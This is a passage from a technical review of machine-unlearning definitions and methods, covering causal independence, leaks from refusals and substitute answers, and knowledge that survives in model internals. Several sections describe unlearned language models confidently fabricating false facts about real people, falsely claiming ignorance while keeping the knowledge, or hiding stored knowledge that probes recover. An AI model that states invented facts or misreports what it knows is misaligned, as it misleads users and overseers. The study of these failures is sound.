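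Shen and colleagues added the arrows between F and R to explain why unlearning so often goes wrong. If a model must forget a picture of a black cat but keep pictures of ginger and grey ones, removing everything it learned from the black cat may damage its ability to recognise cats in general. If it keeps too much about cats, it will still recognise the black one. The problem is real, but the arrows are an odd way to represent it because they form a loop, which the usual rules for causal graphs exclude. The two sets of pictures also resemble each other because both show cats, which no change to a model can alter.

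CaMU builds a counterfactual sample for each forgotten image. It takes a random image from the retain set, adds random noise to it, and attaches a random label other than the forgotten image's own. It then trains the model to represent the forgotten image as it represents the counterfactual one, and to give the forgotten image the random label. It also trains the model to preserve the retained image's original representation and correct label.

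The table shows the percentage of forgotten images that models still classified correctly after unlearning a random 10% of the training data. The last column is for a model that Shen and colleagues merely trained further on retained images.

| Dataset | Retrained | CaMU | Further training only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.79 | 99.12 | 98.46 |
| Clothing | 91.00 | 90.96 | 92.49 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 79.91 | 81.64 | 83.76 |
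| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 55.40 | 60.92 | 61.16 |

The retrained models got most of these images right without having seen them, because they had learned from similar ones. Random labels are therefore a strange choice, since CaMU would have misclassified every forgotten image if training had fully reached its target. It came close to the retrained model on the first three datasets only because it fell well short of that target. On CIFAR-100, it forgot hardly more than further training did.

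CaMU did better at removing a whole class of images. The retrained model cannot predict that class because its training data contains no examples of it, and both models scored zero on the class in all four datasets. On CIFAR-10, CaMU took 42 seconds and retraining took 764.

A retrained model does not label forgotten images at random. In *Debiasing Machine Unlearning with Counterfactual Examples*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) retrained a CIFAR-100 model without the rabbit images, and it classified 37% of them as hamsters, 26% as mice and 19% as squirrels. They therefore replaced random labels with targets from a similar class. Their method alters the identifying parts of a forgotten image until the original model classifies it as another, related animal. It then trains the new model to treat the two images alike.

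### Changing the data and learning about the data

Differential privacy, the source of the (ε, δ) inequalities, applies to algorithms that compute a result from many people's data. In its basic form, changing one person's data can multiply or divide the probability of any result by at most e^ε. Researchers disagreed for years about whether this guarantee implicitly assumes that people's data are independent. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2020), in *SoK: Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, trace the disagreement to two meanings of "changing".

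In their example, Ada and her son Byron both take part in a health survey about a genetic disease. Ada's genes affect Byron's, so her answer is evidence about his. Suppose ε = 0.1 and Byron always has the same status as his mother. If we learn that Ada answered "positive" instead of "negative", we also learn that Byron did, and the probability of a given survey result can differ by a factor of e^0.2, or 1.22. If somebody changes only Ada's entry in the database, Byron's entry stays the same and the factor is at most e^0.1, or 1.11.

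The guarantee is therefore about P(result | do(Ada's entry = x)), and it needs no assumption about how people's data are related. The version with ordinary conditioning, P(result | Ada's entry = x), holds in general only with an extra assumption, such as independent entries. Tschantz, Sen and Datta point out that limiting causation does not limit correlation, for the same reason that correlation does not imply causation. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a later thesis, extends the causal reading to attackers who know only part of the data.

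The same distinction applies to unlearning. If the retain set contains the interview about the author's childhood, the retrained model's answers still depend on F, so Y ⊥ F | Q fails. The retraining standard is met all the same, and rewriting the document by hand would change nothing:

P(Y | Q, do(F = Lisbon)) = P(Y | Q, do(F = Oslo))

Cutting two arrows is enough to give independence in Li and colleagues' graph because it has no variable for the retain set. In a graph that includes one, we need to change the definition slightly, either by setting F from outside, as in the equation above, or by also conditioning on the retain set and requiring Y ⊥ F | Q, R. Tschantz, Sen and Datta prove the matching result for privacy, where conditioning on all the other entries gives the same guarantee as intervening.

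They also show why such a guarantee has to hold for every possible dataset. Suppose an algorithm takes a number from each of two people and returns 0 if both numbers are 2, and the result of a fair coin toss otherwise. In a population where nobody's number is 2, changing one person's number to 2 doesn't change the odds of either result, so the algorithm seems to ignore each person's number. But if both numbers are changed to 2, it always returns 0.

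Finally, they borrow the computer scientist Frank McSherry's distinction between secrets about you and secrets from you. Ada's genetic status is a secret about her, which Byron's data can also reveal. Her survey entry is a secret from her, in the sense that she supplied it. Differential privacy and retraining deal with secrets from a person, while Liu and colleagues' targeted unlearning deals with secrets about them.

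### The dispute over the word

*Position* argues that "machine unlearning" should mean only approximate or exact agreement with a model retrained without a precisely specified forget set. It proposes other names for other aims, such as suppression for lowering the probability of an answer and refusal training for teaching a model to decline. It classes Eldan and Russinovich's name swapping, and training on counterfactual answers in general, as knowledge editing, which would include CiPO. It objects that researchers often promise the effect of deleting data but report only that the model no longer gives the old answer.

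Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, also want two terms, but they assign "unlearning" the other way round. They use "untraining" for matching a model retrained without the forget set, and "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, of which the forget set contains only some examples. The standard for unlearning is a model retrained without any of the training examples that show the behaviour, including those the developer has not found.

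The two aims can require opposite actions, because a retrained model may still answer a forgotten question correctly by generalising. Triantafillou and colleagues measure this with a memorisation score, which is the probability that a model gets an example right if it trained on it, minus the probability if it did not. A picture of a cat mislabelled "chair" scores high, since a model would be unlikely to guess that label without training on the picture. An ordinary picture of a cat scores close to zero. In the four-city example, the score is 0.91 − 0.55 = 0.36 if the document says Lisbon and 0.91 − 0.15 = 0.76 if it says Oslo.

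If every example in the forget set has a score near zero and little effect on other examples, untraining should barely change the model, but removing the concept behind those examples would still require a large change. The clearest case is a model trained with differential privacy. It already meets the approximate definition for the deletion of any single record, so the developer doesn't have to do anything, even though the model may still answer questions about the subject well. For k records, the guarantee weakens from ε to kε.

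Confusing the two aims causes practical problems. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on removing corrupted training data. In these experiments, methods that worked when developers had found all the corrupted examples failed badly when they had found only some. The choice of test also matters, because an attacker may be unable to tell whether a hazardous document was in the training data even though the model can still explain how to make the weapon it describes.

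The main objection to the retraining standard is that many requests don't name specific records. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) contrasts requests about particular items, such as clinical records, with requests about open-ended subjects, such as biosecurity. For open-ended subjects, it defines the ideal forget set as the matching training data plus every other text with the same information. It still treats retraining without the actual matching data as the best available reference, but outsiders usually lack a large language model's full training data. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) starts from the usual definition of the forget set as part of the training data. But for requests that list people or things, it takes the forget set to be whatever the model has learned about them, which nobody can delete from a dataset before retraining.

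Choosing records to represent a subject is also risky. *Confess What You Know* (2026) finds that an incomplete request leaves memorised data behind, while a request padded with data the model never saw seriously damages knowledge the model should keep. By the retraining standard, the padding should have no effect, because removing data that was never in the training set leaves the set unchanged. But gradient ascent pushes the model away from the extra text whether or not the model was trained on it.

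*Position* replies that a definition can be right even if it is too expensive to meet. Researchers who cannot retrain a large model can compare with a substitute, such as the last checkpoint saved before training on the forget set began, or say openly that they are pursuing a different goal. This answers the objection about cost well, but it is weaker where the records are unknown, because a developer then cannot say which model the substitute should approximate.

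Triantafillou and colleagues accept a similar limit on their definition, which requires a well-defined part of the training data that shows the behaviour. They note that researchers working with other companies' models may be using forget sets that were never in the training data. A general ability such as detecting edges in images can come from almost any picture, so there is no natural set of examples to leave out.

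## What should a model that has forgotten say?

Under the retraining standard, an unlearned model has one correct output distribution for each question. The causal definition allows many, because it requires only that outputs be independent of the forget set given the question (Y ⊥ F | Q). A model meets this condition by following any rule that depends only on the question, such as always saying "I don't know", printing random characters or answering "Quito" every time.

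*Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) comes close to such a rule. Its method, EMDU, works on language models that fill in blanked-out words instead of writing from left to right. After EMDU, the model usually returns an empty answer to questions about the forget set and keeps answering others. Gibberish is less reliable, because it satisfies the condition only if its distribution is the same whatever the document contained. In one example from the paper, a model that had undergone gradient ascent answered a question about an author's name and birthplace with a jumble of words that included his full name, city and country.

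A utility requirement rules out a model that refuses everything, because the model must still answer questions about the retain set. But utility scores usually leave out questions about the forget set, so they don't determine what the model should say there. EMDU can meet both requirements by staying silent on those questions, so the developer also has to specify an output for them. Li and colleagues do this by asking what the model would say if it had never been exposed to the knowledge, but their method makes the answer depend on the forget set again.

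### The path through the unlearning procedure

Most unlearning methods read the forget set, so the document can also affect the final model through the changes that unlearning makes. If U stands for those changes, the graph needs an arrow F → U and a path from U to the output, but Li and colleagues' graph has no U. A method could erase everything the model learned from the document in training and still make the output depend on F through U.

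In CiPO, for example, Li and colleagues call their replacement responses "explicitly F-independent", but the prompt that produces them includes the original answer and requires a different one. If the document says Lisbon, the replacement can be Oslo or Quito, but never Lisbon. Anyone who knows how the method works and gets the answer "Quito" can therefore rule out Quito as the original answer.

To measure this leak, suppose there are n equally likely answers, and the replacement is equally likely to be any of the n − 1 false ones. Suppose also that training fully succeeds, so the model always gives the replacement. The observer knows all this, and knows that the question was in the forget set. Before asking, the observer's uncertainty is log₂ n bits. Afterwards, n − 1 answers remain equally likely, so it is log₂(n − 1) bits. The difference is the mutual information between the document and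 the output, which is zero only if they are independent:

I(F; Y | Q = q) = log₂ n − log₂(n − 1) = log₂(n / (n − 1))

| Possible answers | Leak in bits | Share of the full answer | Observer's chance of guessing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | rises from 50% to 100% |
| 4 | 0.415 | 21% | rises from 25% to 33% |
| 100 | 0.0145 | 0.2% | rises from 1% to 1.01% |

When a question has only two possible answers, replacing one with the other reveals the original. If the forgotten fact is whether somebody has a criminal record, the only way to change the answer is to reverse it, so an observer who knows it was changed can infer the original answer.

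Assuming that the model chooses evenly among false answers favours CiPO. Any rule that always avoids the truth eliminates at least one candidate, so with equally likely answers it leaks at least log₂(n / (n − 1)) bits. An uneven choice leaks more. Suppose the author's Portuguese-looking surname makes Lisbon the most plausible city, so the model answers "Lisbon" unless the document says Lisbon, in which case it answers "Quito". Anyone who sees "Quito" then knows that the document said Lisbon, and the average leak is 0.81 bits. CiPO's prompt asks for a plausible answer, which encourages such preferences. It also forbids a replacement longer than the original, so a long replacement rules out short originals.

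Leaks can also add up across questions. If three differently worded questions about the author's birthplace receive the replacements Oslo, Quito and Turin, only Lisbon is left as a candidate. Writing one consistent false biography per author would prevent this, and Ye and colleagues found that it also reduces damage to other knowledge.

### Avoiding the truth leaves a trace

Methods that suppress the true answer without inventing a replacement have the same problem. In the four-city example, lowering the documented city's probability from 0.91 to 0.25, with the rest spread evenly, reduces the leak from 1.42 bits to zero. Lowering the probability further, to 0.01, raises the leak to 0.35 bits.

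*ForgetMark* (2026) uses this effect deliberately to help a model's owner recognise stolen copies. The owner picks questions that the model answers confidently and consistently, then trains the model to give those answers a low probability. A suspect model that also gives them an unusually low probability is probably a copy, since a model without this training would be unlikely to do so.

Some evaluations reward the same pattern. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) presents CURE, which looks up the material to be excluded and rewrites answers that leak it. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, CURE reduced correct answers from 62% to 0.08%, while 97% of replies still named one of the options. The paper treats lower accuracy as better. But a model without the knowledge would guess correctly about 25% of the time, and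 *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses that figure as the target on the same benchmark. A model that knew nothing about the subject could not choose a wrong option almost every time.

### How much CiPO's leak matters

The best defence of CiPO is that most questions are open-ended. A question about somebody's name has thousands of possible answers, so ruling out one of them tells an observer almost nothing. To rule it out, the observer also has to know that the question was in the forget set. A fluent false answer gives no obvious sign of this, and somebody who did not know would probably believe it. The knowledge left in the model is a larger problem than what an observer can rule out, since the model still answered about a third of the forgotten questions about real people correctly after CiPO.

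CiPO could also avoid the leak by choosing replacement answers without reference to the true one. The developer could draw them at random from a list of candidates, or use a separate model that was never trained on the document. The separate model could supply just the answer and leave the original model to write the reasoning trace in its own style. Deleting the true answer from the original model's prompt would not be enough, because that model was trained on the document and would often produce the answer anyway.

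If a model picks at random among four cities, it will name the true one a quarter of the time. Independence requires these coincidences, because a model could avoid the true city every time only if that city had influenced it. But a person who asked a company to delete their birthplace may not accept a model that states it, even by chance. Making the output independent of a fact is therefore a different goal from ensuring that the model never states it, and the two goals conflict most when there are few possible answers.

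### Refusals and averages under the same test

Answering "I don't know" reveals nothing about which city the document named. But Li and colleagues object that if a model refuses only the questions in the forget set, users can tell that the developer removed something. They cite a paper about jailbreaking models by suppressing refusals, but *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) supports the point better. It shows that unusual refusals can disclose a sensitive association, such as one between a patient and HIV treatment, even if the model never outputs the deleted answer.

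*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) has figures that show how informative a refusal can be. Its method trains a model to answer forgotten questions with "No idea". The paper's authors then asked 400 questions that the model should still answer, on subjects close to the forgotten ones, in ten wordings each. Only 3.4% of the 4,000 replies were refusals. Suppose one in ten questions in this area is about removed material, and the model always refuses those. After a refusal, the probability that the question was about removed material rises from 10% to

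0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.034) = 77%

For questions about space missions, which the model wrongly refused only 0.5% of the time, the figure rises to 96%. The exact phrase "No idea" never appeared in the 4,000 replies, so seeing it would be even stronger evidence.

The low rate of unnecessary refusals is good for users, but it also makes each refusal a sign that the model has forgotten the answer. Hiding which answers were forgotten would require the model to refuse neighbouring questions just as often, which would make it much less useful. The disclosure matters only if the removal itself is meant to be secret. A publisher that has publicly demanded the removal of its articles loses nothing if the model refuses to quote them, but a patient whose records were removed might be badly harmed if refusals revealed the removal.

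The average over substitute names in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* does better on the test of independence. Liu and colleagues use the same 20 names for every person, so the choice of names does not depend on the facts to be forgotten. The average also does not exclude the true answer, since the model may happen to produce it for one of the substitutes. The facts can still have some influence, because the model is given the person's real page during unlearning, and its prediction for one word may depend on true facts earlier on the page. Their variant that trains on invented biographies removes this path too.

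One of the methods they compare with their own fails the test. It trains the model on its original predictions after lowering the true next token's score by 10, which divides that token's odds by about 22,000. This would reduce a probability of 0.91 for "Lisbon" to about 0.0005. If the other three cities shared the rest equally, the output would reveal 0.41 bits, almost as much as a replacement that never gives the true answer.

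The 20-name model's frequent refusals could also reveal that the developer removed something. They are less suspicious for the little-known people in Liu and colleagues' benchmark than they would be for a celebrity, because most models can answer questions about celebrities.

### Refusing, inventing or guessing

The table compares these options for the four-city example, averaged over the four documents. The substitute-name row uses the earlier illustration, in which each city has an average probability of 0.15 and "I don't know" has 0.40.

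| Output | States the true city | States a false city | Bits revealed about the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91% | 9% | 1.42 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Random false city | 0% | 100% | 0.415 |
| Average over substitute names | 15% | 45% | 0 |
| Retrained model's guess | 25% | 75% | 0 |

The retrained model prefers Lisbon, but the document is equally likely to name any of the four cities, so the model's guess is wrong 75% of the time. An accurate imitation of it would therefore also tell users many falsehoods. With 100 possible answers, the guess would be wrong 99% of the time, which is hardly better than a deliberate invention. The important difference for users is then whether the model presents its answer as a guess.

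Liu and colleagues count invented facts as a failure, but their scoring only partly penalises them. They instruct GPT-4, the judge, to give a false answer full marks for privacy and to accept fabricated information as an appropriate response when rating quality. Only the refusal rate penalises invented facts. CiPO, by contrast, trains the model on them.

Gu and colleagues agree with Liu and colleagues. Their definition of honest unlearning requires a model to consistently admit that it doesn't know the forgotten material. A model fails if it fabricates a substitute, or if it refuses once but answers when the user rephrases the question. They argue that plausible substitutes mislead users more than openly stating uncertainty does. In one of their examples, a model unlearned with RMU made up a description of Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of severe cardiovascular risks. Relying on that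 description could be dangerous for a patient.

Getting a model to refuse consistently is difficult. In Gu and colleagues' tests on hazardous biology, a model unlearned with RMU refused only 1.4% of the questions. Further training to say "I don't know" raised this to 63%, but when they asked each question twice, the model refused both times on only 26%. Their method, ReVa, trains the model to respond to forgotten material with the pattern of internal activations that appears when it refuses. With ReVa, the model refused 61% of questions when asked once and 45% both times when asked twice. When they combined ReVa with a different unlearning method, BLUR, the figures were 64% and 63%.

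An apparent admission of ignorance can be meaningless. Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option to multiple-choice questions, and models trained with gradient ascent or NPO chose it often. But these models also often chose the fifth option when it was "I like the weather in California". When Gu and colleagues shuffled the options, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 18% of the time, both close to the 20% expected from guessing. An admission of ignorance can also be false because the model still has the knowledge, as Gu and colleagues found with one model trained to refuse.

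Invented answers matter more when they concern real people. Li and colleagues show CiPO replacing an invented author's International Health Literature Award with an African Union Prize for Literature, which harms nobody. But they also applied CiPO to about 130 questions about public figures, which meant training models to state falsehoods about them. The damage can go beyond the forgotten fact. After different unlearning methods, Liu and colleagues' models described the humanist and poet Benedetto Varchi as a mathematician, physicist and engineer, or as a physician and alchemist. One answered a question about him by describing Pope Benedict XVI. A living person who asked a company to remove an embarrassing fact could find it replaced with a worse, false claim. Article 5 of the GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, so a company that replaces a true fact with an invented one to solve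 one legal problem may create another.

CiPO may also make the model sound more certain. Before unlearning, the model's trace about Daniel Defoe's year of birth included several dates and repeated expressions of doubt, and ended with 1660, which Li and colleagues counted as correct. CiPO's replacement traces are meant to sound confident, so after unlearning the model could confidently give a user a false date.

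For facts about real people, refusal therefore seems the better choice unless the removal has to stay secret. If it does, a guess that the model labels as uncertain would reveal less than a refusal and mislead less than a confident invention. CiPO could train on such guesses if its prompts asked for uncertain answers instead of confident ones and the developer chose the answers without looking at the true ones.

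### When the question supplies the forgotten fact

A user may paste the deleted document into the prompt and ask where the author was born. The document is then part of the question Q. If it gives Lisbon as the birthplace, all four models in the example can answer "Lisbon" with the same high probability, whichever city their own training document named. The independence condition allows this because their answers depend on what the user supplied, not on F.

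However, the condition does not require a model to use the supplied text. If a model ignores that text and always says "I don't know", its outputs are also independent of F. For a weapon recipe, the developer may even prefer that the model refuse when a user supplies part of it. But if a publisher has had a book removed from a model, a reader who pastes in a chapter can reasonably expect a correct summary.

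Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, tested whether unlearned models can still use forgotten information when it appears in the prompt. They applied six unlearning methods to two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B, using the 5% forget set from TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. They asked each forgotten question alone, then again with the original answer in the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged whether each reply was correct and agreed with a human on 97.5% of a sample of 120.

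All six methods reduced Gemma's accuracy when the prompt supplied the fact, by 15.5% to 100% of its original level. When the prompt said the author Hina Ameen grew up in Karachi, the model unlearned with NPO still answered Tokyo. Peng and colleagues attribute this to training that penalises the forgotten answer itself, which makes the model less likely to give that answer even when the prompt contains it.

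To prevent this, they added a term to the training loss that keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's whenever the prompt contains the forgotten fact. With d for the supplied text, P for the original model and P′ for the model in training, the term is the average over the forget set of

KL( P′(· | q, d) ‖ P(· | q, d) )

They tested the term with NPO, RMU and UNDIAL, three methods that had made models forget well without losing much utility. Unlike the other two, UNDIAL trains the model on adjusted versions of its own predictions. The figures are the shares of replies the judge marked correct.

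| Model and method | Question alone | Fact supplied | Question alone, with new term | Fact supplied, with new term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, NPO | 19% | 81% | 25% | 98% |
| Gemma, RMU | 0% | 0% | 1% | 99% |
| Gemma, UNDIAL | 39% | 82% | 38% | 98% |
| Qwen, NPO | 14% | 84% | 20% | 95% |
| Qwen, RMU | 0% | 5% | 1% | 97% |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 38% | 97% | 39% | 98% |

The new term almost completely restored the models' ability to use supplied facts. The most striking case is RMU on Gemma, which went from 0% to 99% with the fact supplied but only from 0% to 1% without it. With NPO, the term also increased recall from the question alone by six percentage points, the most Peng and colleagues allowed when choosing the term's weight. They acknowledge that restoring the use of supplied facts can weaken forgetting. The term requires training on the forgotten facts, so it creates another path from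 the forget set to the output.

Peng and colleagues found that UNDIAL preserved the use of supplied facts better than the other methods they tested. They suggest this is because UNDIAL trains toward a new target instead of only penalising the old answer. They did not test CiPO, which does both, so their results do not show which effect would be stronger. A model trained with CiPO might still answer "Shun-Lin Kao" when a reader has pasted Wei-Jun Chen's biography into the prompt.

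A model that fails to use supplied facts does not necessarily violate independence. If it produces the same nonsense whatever the forgotten document said, its output is independent of the document, though useless. But suppose the document said Lisbon, and the unlearned model repeats "Oslo" 98% of the time when the prompt supplies it, but repeats "Lisbon" only 60% of the time. A model whose document said Oslo would show the opposite pattern, so the answer to a given prompt would depend on F. In their main test, Peng and colleagues supplied only the true facts, so the test cannot distinguish a general failure to read the prompt from a selective one. Liu and colleagues, who trained on invented biographies, had a related concern. They wanted the unlearned model to follow the prompt even where it contradicted what the model had learned.

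In a harder test, Peng and colleagues put the true statement in the prompt alongside false ones that contradicted it. With five false statements, Gemma gave the correct answer 82% of the time after UNDIAL and 35% after RMU, both with the new term. If nothing in the prompt indicates which of the six statements is true, a model independent of the forget set should be right only about 17% of the time, yet Peng and colleagues count higher scores as better. Scores above that level could mean that the model still remembers the answer, which would fit with UNDIAL's weaker forgetting. They could also come from the position or wording of the true statement. Running the same test on a retrained model would help to tell these explanations apart.

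## Do independent outputs show that the knowledge is gone?

A model can stop revealing the forget set's contents and still store them. The causal definition, Y ⊥ F | Q, requires only that the outputs Y be independent of the forget set F given the question Q. F influences Y through the model's parameters θ (F → θ → Y), and unlearning can break either link.

If the parameters are independent of F, with the retain set R held fixed, then the answer to every question is too, and it stays independent after any later change to the model that doesn't use F. Koloskova and colleagues' certified method is designed to meet this stronger condition. If only the outputs are independent, the parameters may still hold suppressed knowledge that a later update can bring back, as sometimes happens in practice.

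### How equal outputs can hide different internals

Suppose the last layer of each four-city model computes its answer from three numbers but gives the third a weight of zero. The third number could be 0 if the document said Lisbon, 1 for Oslo, 2 for Quito and 3 for Turin. All four models could then answer the birthplace question identically, so Y ⊥ F | Q would hold, but anyone who could inspect the third number would know which city the document stated.

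Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, prove a general version for classifiers. The last layer multiplies the model's internal representation h by a matrix W to get a score for each class. If Wz = 0 for some nonzero vector z, adding z to the representation leaves the scores unchanged, since W(h + z) = Wh. Adding z only for the forgotten images gives a model with exactly the same outputs as a retrained model but different internal representations.

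A language model may have no such vector, because its last layer scores tens of thousands of tokens from a few thousand numbers. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker condition. Models turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, whose output stays the same when a constant is added to every score. So if moving the representation along some direction shifts all the scores equally, up to a small error ε, the output barely changes.

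Let S be the content of the correct answer, H the model's internal state, X the text so far and Z the next token. Reisizadeh and colleagues derive two limits on mutual information:

I(S; H) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

I(S; Z | X) ≤ ε² Var(μ)

Here μ is the average position along the hidden direction for each answer, and τ² is the variance of the noise around it. N(μ) measures the spread of μ and equals its variance when μ is normally distributed. If N(μ) = 3, τ² = 1 and ε = 0.01, the internal state carries at least 1 bit of information about the answer, while the next token carries at most about 0.0004 bits.

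The two limits are not quite comparable, because only the second is conditional on the text so far. In a fixed model, that text determines the internal state, so someone who knows the text learns nothing more from the state. The argument works better if the forget set varies, as the causal definition requires. The four city models receive the same question, and their internal states differ only because their documents differed.

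### Image classifiers compared with retrained ones

These proofs only show what is possible. To test what unlearning methods actually do, Yong and colleagues applied seven of them to ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, to make it forget one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. They also trained ten models from scratch without that class, to see how much retrained models differ from one another, and used another retrained model as a control.

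They compared internal representations using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures, from 0 to 1, how well two models agree on the similarity of each pair of images. They also froze each model and trained a new last layer, called a linear probe, on all ten classes to see whether the representation still distinguished the forgotten class. Accuracy and probe results below are percentages, and CKA is the average agreement with the retrained models on forgotten images.

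| Model | Accuracy, forgotten class | Accuracy, other classes | CKA | Probe, forgotten class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65 | 98.35 | 0.580 | 98.20 |
| Retrained (control) | 0 | 98.74 | 0.800 | 45.14 |
| SCRUB | 0 | 98.98 | 0.517 | 46.02 |
| Boundary Shrink | 13.55 | 84.27 | 0.443 | 49.38 |
| UNSIR | 0 | 27.55 | 0.017 | 54.18 |
| Amnesiac | 0 | 97.87 | 0.087 | 74.68 |
| SSD | 0 | 97.39 | 0.603 | 70.24 |
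| POUR-P | 0 | 98.36 | 0.627 | 83.38 |
| POUR-D | 0.02 | 96.90 | 0.630 | 70.24 |

SCRUB, Amnesiac, SSD and both versions of POUR succeeded when judged by accuracy alone. But pairs of retrained models had CKA scores between about 0.78 and 0.84, and every unlearned model scored below that range. SSD and POUR moved the model only slightly closer to the retrained ones, and SCRUB moved it further away.

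The methods also changed the representations of retained images, which they were supposed to leave alone. Yong and colleagues compared how unlearning and retraining each shifted the average representation. For forgotten images, the two shifts pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.70 and 0.93. For retained images, the similarities ranged from −0.34 to 0.40, compared with 0.54 for the control. SCRUB shifted the average representation of retained images more than four times as far as retraining did.

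The control model had never seen the forgotten class, but a probe on its representations still identified 45% of that class's images, compared with 10% for guessing. Features learned from other classes evidently help to distinguish the forgotten one. Only accuracy above 45% therefore suggests that something from the forget set remains, and four of the methods exceeded that baseline by 25 to 38 percentage points.

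CKA and the probe also rank the methods differently. SCRUB looks almost perfect on the probe but poor on CKA, while POUR-P has one of the best CKA scores and the worst probe result. A low CKA score shows only that a model differs from a retrained one, which can happen because unlearning scrambled its representations. UNSIR's CKA score is close to zero, and the model also lost most of its accuracy on the other classes. *Position* similarly argues that scrambling a language model's internal representations makes selected questions harder to answer but does not produce the behaviour of a retrained model.

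The probe also did not reliably predict whether forgotten knowledge would return. SSD and POUR-D models that regained the class did so sooner than retrained models learned it, which suggests some of the original learning had survived. Amnesiac models had a probe result of 75% but did not regain the class in any of three runs.

Yong and colleagues accept that output tests may be enough when outsiders can only query a model, but these tests are not enough when a developer publishes the parameters or gives an auditor access to them. The experiments only test removing whole classes from image classifiers. Training the ten reference models took about one GPU-hour in total, but training a similar set of large language models from scratch would be too expensive.

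### Evidence from language models

Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a small decoder at each layer of unlearned language models to turn the internal state back into text. They trained each decoder on some of the forget-set questions and tested it on others. One question was in which year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After unlearning with NPO, LLaMA2-7B's answer was 2004, but the decoder at layer 28 produced the correct year, 2005. The same happened with two other unlearning methods, after which the model's final answers were 2001 and 2000.

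RMU, which scrambles activations, had looked robust when researchers used linear probes to choose among a few answers, but a decoder that could write free text extracted much more. Reisizadeh and colleagues' method, PARS, trains a model so that even the best decoder they can fit extracts as little as possible. This is a stronger requirement than hiding the answer from the output, but a better decoder than those used in training might still extract the knowledge.

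*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that unlearning barely changed internal states in the first two-thirds of the layers and changed them sharply only in the later ones. It concludes that the encoding of the sensitive knowledge stays largely intact. This conclusion is plausible, but similarity in early layers is weak evidence for it, because even complete forgetting might leave those layers almost unchanged. In Yong and colleagues' image classifiers, the early layers of the original and retrained models were also very similar, with CKA scores of about 0.9.

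*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows how suppression can work in a small network whose output unit responds only when its input exceeds a threshold. Training could push the signal for an unwanted feature below that threshold, so the output disappeared even though the network still distinguished cases with the feature from those without it. The paper cautions that this does not establish the same mechanism in language models.

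### Causal Routing for Unlearning

Researchers can also intervene directly on a model's components. Setting a neuron's activation to zero and observing the output is an ordinary use of the do-operator, and it measures how the output depends on that neuron. Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, turn this kind of intervention into an unlearning method, CRU:

1. Run the original model over the forget set and record the output of each of its last four blocks, the repeated units that make up the network.
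2. In each block, select the neurons whose average activation varies most from one text to the next. A "neuron" here is one number in the block's output.
3. Attach a small network, called a router, to each block. For every token, the router assigns each selected neuron a gate between 0 and 1, which multiplies its activation.
4. Train only the routers, so that gates close on the forget set and stay open on the retain set.

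With w̄_F and w̄_R for the average gate on the two sets, the loss for each block is

ℓ = w̄_F + λ(w̄_R − 1)²

A router that could not distinguish the two sets would have the same average gate, w, on both. With λ = 1, the loss w + (w − 1)² is lowest at w = 0.5. On TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, the trained gates instead averaged 0.01 to 0.06 on the forget set and 0.79 to 0.85 on the retain set.

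CRU works well by output measures. When the task was to make Llama 3.1 forget 10% of the authors, NPO left the model with no measurable utility, while CRU kept a utility score of 0.53. On RWKU, a benchmark about real people, CRU reduced the overlap between the replies and the correct answers from 0.532 to 0.048 on average across 20 people. On adversarial questions the overlap was 0.052, compared with 0.250 for the next-best method. However, CRU also lowered the model's general knowledge score on MMLU from 0.681 to 0.636 and slightly raised the risk that an attacker could tell what was in the training data. It needed 14 GiB of memory on TOFU, compared with 71 GiB for other methods.

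The abstract goes further and describes CRU as statistically indistinguishable from the retrained model on TOFU, but the detailed results are narrower. With 1% of authors to forget, the Llama model just missed the threshold, and with 10%, the text names only Phi-3 as passing. Passing means only that the test did not detect a difference, so the two models may still behave differently.

Prenkaj and colleagues also conclude from the RWKU results that the knowledge is "gone, not merely harder to reach", but CRU's design rules this out. CRU leaves every parameter of the original model unchanged, so whatever the forget set contributed to those parameters is still there. The paper's appendix notes that deleting the routers restores the original model exactly. The low scores show that the routers suppress the answers well, even under adversarial questioning, but they don't show that the knowledge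 was erased. Suppression is still useful if the developer controls access to the model.

The word "causal" in the method's name refers to the effect of neurons on outputs, whereas Li and colleagues' definition concerns the effect of training data. Because CRU does not change the original parameters, any change in behaviour must come from the gated neurons. The forget set affects the parameters, which affect the activations and then the output. CRU intervenes on the activations and leaves the forget set's effect on the parameters intact. The routers give the forget set a second way to affect the output, because they learn from it which inputs to suppress.

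Which neurons matter is also less clear than the name suggests. Gating randomly chosen neurons in the same blocks barely affected the model, so the selection step has some effect. But when Prenkaj and colleagues selected neurons using the retain set instead, 27% of the neurons selected with the forget set reappeared for Llama and 59% for Qwen. They describe the great majority of the gated neurons as specific to the forget set, but that is not true for Qwen. The loss also depends only on average gate values, so two routers can have the same loss while suppressing different neurons.

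### When the forget and retain sets share facts

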